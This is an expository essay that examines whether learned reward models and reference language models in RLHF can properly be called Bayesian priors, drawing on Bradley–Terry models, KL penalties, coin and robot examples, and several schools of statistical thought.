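# Calling a learned reward model a prior: what the Bayesian description explains and what it hides

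## Reward models and Bayes' rule

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, set before taking the data at hand into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with those data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. Researchers who train language models to respond in ways people prefer have borrowed these terms for parts of their methods, and in several cases what they call a prior is itself a trained neural network. This network may be a language model or a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones people (or an AI judge) would prefer. The name is reasonable because such a network already reflects a great deal of someone's data and opinions before the new data arrive. But the name also suggests that what statisticians know about priors applies to the network, and much of that knowledge depends on conditions that a trained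 network may or may not meet.

### From judgements to scores

Reward models are part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

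The preference data usually consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it and a label showing which response a labeler judged better. Ideally, the responses are sampled from the model in training or a closely related one. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, labelers rated how strongly they preferred one response over the other on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe later work built on, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. According to Lambert, a smallish commercial contract for such labels runs for around six weeks and costs about $500,000. Partly for this reason, many newer teams have an AI model judge the responses or use a reward model that someone else has trained.

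A label records only which of two responses a labeler preferred. Both may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is just less wrong or better worded. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that labelers judge under instructions and time pressure and in a cultural context, and that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. Labelers also disagree with each other, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% in an early study of summarisation and 72% in the InstructGPT work, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

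To turn comparisons into scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88, and 3 gives 0.95. If every pair had the same reward difference and two labelers chose independently according to this formula, a 72% agreement rate would correspond to a difference of about 1.6.

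The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts how preferences can fit together. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time (a reward difference of 1) and B to C equally often, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time (a difference of 2). Real preferences need not follow this pattern, and Lambert notes that measured ones may not even be transitive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

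To build a reward model, the developer takes a language model, usually the one that already follows instructions, and adds a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and response. For each preference pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. When the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. When it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which is equivalent to making the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry assumption. This is a maximum likelihood fit, and it amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

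Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a single score means nothing by itself. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and mentions that earlier projects shifted their rewards to average zero for each prompt. Without such a convention, nobody can compare a score of 4 on one prompt with a score of 4 on another. The labels inform only the reward gap, which is the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

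### Training against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy. Here that means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which training will shift towards responses with high scores. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, and the whole objective reads:

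$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. One can estimate the KL term by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. A response that is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With the coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is roughly 0.14 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

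The KL penalty is used partly because reward models are wrong in places. It keeps the policy close to text on which, as Rafailov and colleagues put it, the reward model is accurate. Policies that drift too far repeat text, switch languages mid-answer, or write tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong results. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a flawless reward model, if only reward counted, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response and lose the original model's variety. Most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty in 2026.

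### A coin under two priors

Nothing so far has needed Bayes' rule. The rule concerns an unknown quantity $\theta$ and some observed data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior is $p(\theta)$, and the likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed data $D$ under each possible value of the unknown $\theta$. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is the product of the two, divided by a constant so that it sums to one. People often want a single value instead of a distribution. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the value of $\theta$ that makes the data most probable, without using the prior. The maximum a posteriori estimate (MAP) is the value that maximizes the posterior.

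Grosse, in *Probabilistic Models*, a set of lecture notes, explains all this with a coin whose probability of heads is the unknown. Toss it twice and see two heads. The MLE is then 1, which treats tails as impossible on the strength of two tosses. A prior softens that. The notes use a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For the MAP estimate it behaves just as if one had already seen $a-1$ heads and $b-1$ tails before starting:

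$$\hat\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \frac{N_H + a - 1}{N_H + N_T + a + b - 2}$$

where $N_H$ and $N_T$ count the heads and tails in the real data. Take two people. One thinks the coin is probably fair but holds the view lightly ($a=b=2$, worth one imaginary head and one imaginary tail). The other suspects a coin weighted towards tails ($a=3$, $b=9$, worth two heads and eight tails).

| Data | MLE | MAP, "probably fair" | MAP, "weighted to tails" |
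|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | none | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 heads, 0 tails | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 55 heads, 45 tails | 0.55 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| 550 heads, 450 tails | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.547 |

After two tosses the two people's estimates are further apart than at the start, because the person with the lighter prior changes their estimate faster. The gap then shrinks to 0.03 after a hundred tosses and 0.003 after a thousand. This shrinking influence of a prior as independent data accumulate is called washing out, and it is the main reason statisticians can often be relaxed about a poorly chosen prior.

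This depends heavily on the observations being independent. Grosse fits a distribution to a week of daily high temperatures in Toronto and observes that treating the days as independent samples makes the posterior too confident, because one day's weather resembles the next. In an extreme case, someone could record one coin toss a hundred times, and the calculation would let the data outweigh the prior even though the evidence was a single toss. The amount of data also has to be large relative to the number of unknowns. Neural networks train on thousands or millions of examples but also have thousands or millions of parameters, so it is not obvious in advance whether the data will outweigh a prior on those parameters.

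The coin example also applies to preference pairs. Suppose "heads" means that a labeler prefers response A to response B, and two labelers both prefer A. The maximum likelihood estimate of the preference probability is then 1, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite reward gap. For this pair alone, the loss therefore keeps falling however wide the gap gets. In practice, the same weights are fitted to all pairs, and developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The "probably fair" prior gives an estimate of 0.75 rather than 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1.

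That last number depends on which quantity is treated as the unknown. If the unknown is the reward gap instead, the same prior gives a posterior that peaks at a gap of 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. The height of a probability density depends on the scale used for the unknown, so its peak can move when the scale changes. The posterior still assigns the same probabilities to the same events on either scale. A MAP estimate therefore contains less information than the full posterior, and a method that uses Bayes' rule only to find a MAP estimate uses only part of Bayesian inference.

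### How a penalty becomes a prior

Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum. To find the MAP estimate one maximises

$$\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta)$$

and the first term is just what maximum likelihood maximises. Suppose now that the prior on a parameter is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with centre $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Its logarithm is $-(\theta - m)^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant. Flip the signs, so that the task is to minimise a loss, and the prior has become a squared penalty:

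$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \lambda(\theta - m)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2s^2}$$

Machine-learning practitioners call such terms regularisers and routinely add them, mostly with $m = 0$, to discourage extreme parameter values. A prior with standard deviation 1 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, and one with standard deviation 0.1 to $\lambda = 50$, so a narrower prior means a larger penalty. The course slides *Bayesian Priors* show that a penalty on the parameter's absolute value corresponds to a Laplace prior (a curve with a sharp point at its centre). A flat prior adds no penalty, so the MAP estimate equals the MLE.

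The Toronto temperatures show how the prior's centre, $m$, affects the estimate. The seven readings average −5.97 °C, which is the MLE for the mean. Grosse assumes the readings vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 5. With a Gaussian prior on the mean, centred at 0 and with the same standard deviation, the MAP estimate is −5.2. The prior has exactly the same effect on the estimate as one extra day at 0 °C, so choosing $m$ amounts to adding a reading of that value.

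People readily describe regularisers as priors because of this correspondence. The algebra is exact, but *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* argues that reading a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior is one possible Bayesian interpretation and that others can be equally acceptable. Under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under one prior can minimise a penalised loss whose penalty looks like the negative logarithm of a different prior. So we cannot tell from the penalty alone which prior, if any, somebody had in mind. A developer who tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data may not have had any prior in mind.

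*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes reward-model training itself as computing a MAP estimate of the network's parameters, with Bradley–Terry as the likelihood and explicit and implicit regularisation as the prior. The description fits the formula, but according to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss. That leaves only implicit influences to serve as the prior, such as the network's initial weights and the decision to stop after one pass. Nobody has written that prior down, and it is hard to see how anyone would check it. The word "prior" is also used without a formula, as when Lambert calls the pretrained model from which RLHF begins a "strong prior", meaning roughly that it can already do a lot.

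Researchers have put a trained model in the prior's position more deliberately in three other cases. Korbak and colleagues take the reference language model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. MaPPO, which trains a policy on preference pairs, computes a weight for each pair from a reward model's scores and presents that weight as prior knowledge. Work on residual reward models centres a distribution over reward functions on an existing reward model, just as the squared penalty is centred on $m$.

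## What makes something a prior

Whether a trained model qualifies as a prior $p(\theta)$ depends on the requirements a prior must meet, and statisticians have never agreed on these. Four are common: a prior should be a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, it should not depend on the data that will update it, its spread should express somebody's uncertainty, and somebody should be able to justify its form.

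The person who thinks a coin is probably fair meets all of these requirements. They have a distribution over the probability of heads, chose it before the tosses, made it wide because they are unsure, and can justify it by saying that most coins they have come across were fair. Priors used in practice rarely meet every requirement. Each of the main schools of thought relaxes at least one, and which ones are relaxed varies by school.

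### What the distribution is over

A prior has to be a distribution over the unknown, and a reward model's score of 4 for some response is not a distribution over anything. To get a distribution from scores, someone has to name the unknown and specify how scores become probabilities for its possible values. The unknown also has to be the one that appears in the likelihood. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, suggest that a prior differs from any other probability distribution in that it is meant to be paired with a likelihood.

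They also think the effect of a prior's spread depends on the likelihood it is paired with. Their example is Kanazawa's 2007 paper "Beautiful parents have more daughters", which used a survey of about 3,000 people. The most attractive parents had girls 8 percentage points more often than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior on the true difference, there is a 99.2% chance that beautiful parents have girls more often. But the share of girls among births is very stable, at about 48.5%, and the known differences between groups are around half a point or less. A normal prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points lowers the best estimate from 8 points to 0.007. Widening the standard deviation to 0.5 points gives an estimate of 0.2.

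Using a uniform prior in this problem means assuming that a difference of 20 points is as plausible as one of 0.2. That is a strong assumption, even though a uniform prior looks like an admission of ignorance, so a wide prior is not automatically a modest one. A large sample doesn't guarantee that the prior will have little effect on the result either, since 3,000 people are plenty for detecting a difference of 5 points but far too few for detecting a difference of 0.1.

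### Whose belief it is

For the subjective school, a prior is a person's opinion. De Finetti (1989), in *Probabilism*, first published in 1931, describes probability as the degree of doubt or conviction a person feels about an event whose outcome they don't know. He imagines a numerologist who gives the lottery numbers 7 and 39 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being drawn. To be consistent, the numerologist need only give the pair a probability of at least 0.7, because 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7 and no probability can exceed 1. De Finetti would call the man crazy but not mistaken, just as he wouldn't call someone mistaken for thinking castor oil the most delicious drink in the world. He holds that no experience can prove a probability right or wrong.

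Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, takes a similar view a little more cautiously. On his "personalistic" view, a probability measures a particular individual's confidence, and two reasonable individuals with the same evidence may differ. He admits he has no strong argument that reasoning could never bring them to agree, but he doubts that it could and insists that nobody assume it can until someone shows how.

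Subjectivists require little defense of a prior. Its probabilities must be consistent with each other, but the person who holds them does not have to justify them further. A prior must still be someone's opinion, which makes the term awkward for a neural network. Savage mentions that a theory of individual choice may also apply to families, corporations or nations, so perhaps a developer could hold the probabilities a network produces as its own opinions. Training the network would not be enough for this, because the developer would also have to be willing to bet on those probabilities.

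The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that personal opinion "belongs to the field of psychology". In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he instead proposes that two problems should get the same prior if what we know beforehand is the same for both, a rule he considers psychologically impossible to quarrel with. He accepts an engineer's judgement about a machine's reliability if it rests on calculations of stress and wear, because the analysis can then use those facts and leave out the engineer's personality. This makes a prior much harder to defend, because the defender must cite information, and anyone else with that information should arrive at the same prior.

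The rule also limits what counts as information. Jaynes calls information testable if there is a procedure for determining whether any proposed prior agrees with it. For example, "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, but the fact that a wise acquaintance was very pleased at the suggestion that it might exceed 100 is not. A reward model's scores seem to fall between these, since they are definite numbers but do not by themselves fix a distribution over an unknown. This matters for MaPPO, which cites Jaynes.

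One of his derivations shows the method at work. Suppose the unknown is a probability $\theta$, and we know nothing about it. Jaynes pictures a population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and so hold all sorts of beliefs about it. Everybody then receives the same new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by the same factor $a$:

$$\frac{\theta'}{1-\theta'} = a\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

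If the population as a whole is in a state of total confusion, this shouldn't change how many people hold beliefs in any given range. Multiplying odds by a factor means adding a constant to their logarithm, the log-odds, and only a flat density looks the same after every such shift. Translated back to the probability scale, a flat density in log-odds becomes

$$f(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

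which climbs steeply towards 0 and 1. Strictly speaking this is not a probability distribution, because the area under the curve is infinite. The posterior becomes an ordinary distribution only after at least one success and one failure, so someone who has seen two heads and no tails still doesn't have one. Jaynes, the most demanding of these writers about where a prior comes from, is thus fairly relaxed about whether it is a distribution. (He regards such curves as a first step, to which a realistic problem will add some actual information.)

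He also noticed that updating this curve on one success and one failure gives the uniform distribution. He therefore regarded the uniform prior, which Bayes and Laplace had used to express complete ignorance, as a posterior from those two observations.

### Estimating the prior from the data

*An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (Robbins, 1956) treats the prior as a fact about the world that the experimenter usually doesn't know. Suppose the same kind of problem comes up many times, each time with a different unknown value drawn from the same distribution $G$. Then $G$ is the right prior for each problem. Robbins proposed learning about $G$ from the observations in all the problems together, rather than adopting an arbitrary rule for its form, which he did not think helped.

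For counts that follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for events that happen independently at some average rate), he showed that one need not even work out $G$. The best estimate of the rate behind an observed count $x$ is approximately

$$(x+1)\times\frac{\text{number of problems with count } x+1}{\text{number of problems with count } x}$$

Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, applies this to butterflies. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya and caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times. For a species he caught once, the formula gives a rate of $2 \times 74/118$, or about 1.25 butterflies per two years. For a species he caught twice, it gives $3 \times 44/74$, or about 1.78. The estimate for each species depends on how often Corbet caught the others.

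This abandons the requirement that the prior be independent of the data, since the same observations shape the prior and then update it. In favourable conditions, the loss of accuracy is tiny. Efron simulates 1,500 unknown values in two clusters and observes each one with random noise. Using each observation as the estimate of its value gives an average squared error of 1. Knowing the true distribution of the values reduces the error to 0.563, and estimating that distribution from the observations reduces it to 0.571. With 150 values, the error is about 0.08 higher with the estimated prior than with the true one, but still far lower than with no prior.

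Efron attaches two conditions to using an estimated prior, which people who borrow the idea may forget. The first is that the estimated prior is itself uncertain, and any statement about a single case has to allow for this. He describes a correction by Carl Morris that widens the interval around one estimate by 22% in an example with 20 parallel cases. With thousands of cases, the correction is likely to be small. The second condition is that the pooled cases must be relevant to the one being estimated. An insurance actuary who wants low average error next year might reasonably pool traffic accidents with flood claims, but would not want to include the traffic accidents when estimating one particular flood claim.

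A reward model trained on many prompts and then used on a new one also pools cases. This raises the same question that Efron asks about floods and traffic, in this case whether judgements about poems are relevant to a question about arithmetic. Good average accuracy across all prompts does not show whether they are.

### An assumption to check

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think that priors in applied work can't really be statements of belief. Most statisticians think their models are false, so their degree of belief that the truth lies anywhere in the model's range of possibilities is 0, but a prior has to give that range a total probability of 1. Gelman and Shalizi see a prior as one of a model's assumptions, "more like a regularization device", which makes estimates less sensitive to details of the data. Its spread then reflects a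 trade-off between sensitivity and stability, and need not describe anyone's beliefs.

They still want a defence, which means working out what the assumptions imply and comparing this with data. In their study of American voting, the initial model let each state have its own level of Republican support but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state too. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model also failed after the 2008 election, and they changed it again.

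They revised both priors and likelihoods in this way after looking at the data. A strict subjectivist would object that a prior adjusted to fit the data is no longer independent of them. Gelman and Shalizi would presumably reply that the alternative is to keep a model one knows to be wrong. It is hard to say exactly where checking ends and double use of data begins, and *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman himself considers this philosophy underdeveloped. A prior has observable implications only together with a likelihood, so nobody can check a learned prior in this way until they have written down the likelihood.

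### Priors that nobody has to believe

In another branch of statistics, independence from the data is nearly the whole of what "prior" means. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") provides guarantees about how often a classifier will err on new examples. The classifier here is a randomised one, which draws a rule from a distribution $Q$ each time it makes a prediction. The guarantee compares $Q$ with a reference distribution $P$:

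$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\text{observed error}\;\middle|\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q \mid c)$ is the largest error rate whose divergence from $q$ is at most $c$. The guarantee weakens as $Q$ moves further from $P$.

According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), researchers call $P$ a prior only because it must be independent of the data points used to measure $Q$'s error. Every $P$ that meets this condition yields a valid guarantee, though a poor choice makes the guarantee useless. $P$ therefore doesn't have to represent a belief, and choosing it requires little justification.

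Learned priors are common in PAC-Bayes. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes the usual recipe, which is to split the data, train the prior $P$ on one part, and compute the guarantee on the other. If a classifier errs on 10% of 10,000 examples and has a divergence of 2,000 from a generic $P$, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is below about 38%. If training $P$ on half the examples cuts the divergence to 50, the remaining 5,000 examples give a bound of about 15%. This guarantee is much stronger despite using half as many examples, and it holds as long as the examples that trained $P$ are left out of the calculation.

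*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the ban on using the same data to choose the prior and compute the bound as a limitation of most PAC-Bayes literature, and discusses ways to relax it. One of these, from *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), lets the prior depend on the full sample if the procedure that produces the prior is differentially private, meaning that changing one example hardly changes the distribution of its output. Here too, the guarantee still holds without independence, but it is looser by an amount that has been worked out.

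### Yesterday's posterior

The best argument for calling a trained model a prior is that Bayesians routinely use the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next. A model that has learned from earlier judgements therefore seems a natural candidate for a prior when new judgements arrive.

The mathematics behind this is short. Call the old data $D_1$ and the new data $D_2$. The rules of probability always give

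$$p(\theta \mid D_1, D_2) \;\propto\; p(D_2 \mid \theta, D_1)\; p(\theta \mid D_1)$$

The factor on the right is the posterior from the old data. The calculation uses its value at every $\theta$, so we must carry the whole distribution forward. To get Bayes' rule in its ordinary form, we must also replace $p(D_2 \mid \theta, D_1)$ with $p(D_2 \mid \theta)$. This is valid if the new data are conditionally independent of the old given $\theta$, meaning that someone who already knew $\theta$ could not predict the new data any better by using the old.

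The whole distribution matters in a prior because its peak alone doesn't determine how far new data should move it. Two people start from a uniform prior and watch different coins. One sees 3 heads and 1 tail, and the other sees 300 heads and 100 tails, so both posteriors peak at 0.75. If each coin then comes up tails ten times in a row, the first peak falls to 0.21 and the second only to 0.73. Someone given only the number 0.75 couldn't tell how far to lower it. Ordinary reward-model training likewise produces one set of weights and no record of how firmly the data supported them, so anyone who wants to use the result as a prior has to get the spread from somewhere else.

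Two batches of tosses from a coin of unknown bias are conditionally independent given the bias, but they are not independent. A run of heads in the first batch makes heads in the second more likely, but somebody who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. Batches of preference labels may not be conditionally independent given what people prefer. If yesterday's labelers misread their instructions and the same people label today's pairs, then even somebody who knew exactly what people prefer could use yesterday's labels to predict today's mistakes. In the extreme case, the same preference pair appears in both batches and the calculation counts it twice.

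### A robot that meets both premises

Some systems do carry the full posterior forward. APReL, a software library for robotics research (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), learns what a person wants from two kinds of evidence. The person may first demonstrate the task. The robot then asks questions such as "do you prefer trajectory A or B?", where a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, for instance a car speeding up or slowing down at an intersection.

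The unknown is a list of weights, $\omega$. The designer chooses some measurable features of a trajectory, and its reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The demonstrations $\xi^D$ in the set $\mathcal{D}$ turn an initial distribution $P(\omega)$ into the prior for the questions:

$$\rho^0(\omega) \;\propto\; P(\omega)\prod_{\xi^D \in \mathcal{D}} P(\xi^D \mid \omega)$$

Each answer $q_i$ to a question $Q_i$ then updates it:

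$$\rho^{i+1}(\omega) \;\propto\; P(q_i \mid Q_i, \omega)\;\rho^i(\omega)$$

As a toy example, suppose there are three possible reward functions, for fast, balanced and cautious driving, and the robot initially treats them as equally likely. The person demonstrates by driving rather slowly, which has a probability of 0.1 if they want fast driving, 0.3 if balanced and 0.6 if cautious. Then the robot asks about the intersection, and the person says they would rather speed up. This answer has a probability of 0.9 if they want fast driving, 0.5 if balanced and 0.1 if cautious.

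| Robot's belief | Fast | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the demonstration | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

One answer is enough to move "cautious" from most probable to least probable. If the robot had kept only its best guess after the demonstration, "cautious" would have had a probability of 1 and the others 0, and no number of answers could have changed this. Gelman and Shalizi make the general point that Bayesian updating can never raise the probability of a possibility that the prior set to zero.

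APReL also uses the spread to choose questions. A pairwise comparison yields at most one bit of information, so it matters which comparisons the person sees. One method in the library looks for questions whose possible answers are about equally likely under the current belief. Another picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the reward function. Neither would work with a single best guess, because it would leave no uncertainty to reduce.

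All this holds within the model's assumptions. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the demonstrations and the answers are conditionally independent given the weights, and they say they use a linear reward to keep the calculation tractable. The designer also has to choose a model of how people demonstrate and respond. If a stiff joystick made every demonstration look cautious, a robot whose model omitted the joystick would infer that the person prefers caution. Someone also had to choose $P(\omega)$, the distribution over the weights before any demonstrations, since it came from no earlier data in the system.

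### What the peak leaves out

A MAP estimate discards the uncertainty, as shown by the two coins whose distributions both peak at 0.75. The peak also depends on the scale used, so one value can look favoured even when the belief doesn't favour any.

Somebody who considers every value of a preference probability $p$ equally likely has a flat density, with no peak. The same belief can be expressed in log-odds, which under Bradley–Terry is the reward gap. A gap between 0 and 1 covers the probabilities from 0.50 to 0.73, while a gap between 3 and 4 covers only those from 0.95 to 0.98, so the person gives the first range a probability of 0.23 and the second 0.03. In terms of $p$, the density of the gap is $p(1-p)$, which has a single peak at $p = 0.5$, where the gap is zero. The person now seems to favour indifference between the two responses, though their belief hasn't changed. Jaynes held that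 the form of a prior must change with the scale while its content stays the same, and a peak is part of the form.

The problem can remain even after data are observed. Suppose two labelers both prefer response A, and the prior is flat on $p$, the probability that a labeler prefers A. The MAP estimate of $p$ is then the MLE, $p = 1$, which implies an infinite reward gap. Written as a density over the reward gap, the same posterior is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$ and peaks at $p = 0.75$, a gap of only 1.1. By contrast, the posterior probability that labelers prefer A more than half the time is 0.875 on either scale.

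## The language model as prior and the reward as evidence

In the best-known Bayesian account of RLHF, by Korbak and colleagues, the prior is the reference model, not the reward model, and the reward is the evidence. The unknown quantity is the response to a prompt. The posterior is another language model, which resembles the reference model but gives more probability to responses with high rewards.

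### The policy that maximises the objective

The account rests on some exact algebra. Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL-penalised objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

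This would be a KL divergence multiplied by $-\beta$, except that the values in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their total $Z$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective now reads

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the original policy. In Bayesian terms, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

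Suppose there are only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the reference probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their total, 2.15, gives the target probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.1 |
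|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | under 0.0001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.9999 |

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. A policy that matches the reference model has a reward of 0.50 and no penalty, for a total of 0.50. The target has a reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77 (computed before rounding).

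Each additional point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards affect the odds only through their difference.

### Why reward alone collapses the policy

As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the collapsed policy that maximises reward alone, which here always answers C. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them also maximises reward. Korbak and colleagues cite cases of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

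They concede that someone translating a sentence may want only the best translation. But they think the full distribution is still worth keeping, partly because developers can use it to measure how uncertain the model is. They also point out that a language model's most probable output, its MAP estimate, is often poor.

With any positive $\beta$, every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against collapse, but the guarantee is weak, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy in the example would write A about once in 80 million attempts.

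The penalty also preserves only the variety already in the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this on a small language model. With $\beta = 0.3$, the model scored 0.93 for diversity on the PantryPlan task, close to its 0.91 before training, and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. With the same $\beta$ on the MathIR task, it scored only 0.10 for diversity and solved 21% of problems. With a method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training, it solved 82%, though with even less diversity.

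Some loss of variety is harmless. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a policy becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, even if it still gives all the right ones.

### A target and its approximation

Korbak and colleagues favor the Bayesian view mainly because it separates two tasks, first specifying a target distribution and then finding a way to sample responses from it. The target need not involve a learned reward. To rule out curse words, for example, a developer can set the probability of every response that contains one to zero and rescale the rest.

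Sampling from a target doesn't necessarily require training either. In the example with $\beta = 1$, a developer could sample from the reference model and keep C every time, B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time. About 29% of the samples would survive, and A, B and C would appear among them in the target proportions of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. RLHF instead adjusts the policy's weights to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Statisticians call this variational inference, searching a manageable family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

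A developer can therefore fail by choosing the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly. Bad approximation can bring collapse back even when the target is varied. Suppose the target gives two good answers equal probability, except for a one-in-a-million chance of nonsense, and the network can represent only two policies. One always gives the first good answer, and the other gives each good answer 40% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time. The divergence from the target is 0.69 for the narrow policy and 2.26 for the broad one, so training favours the narrow one.

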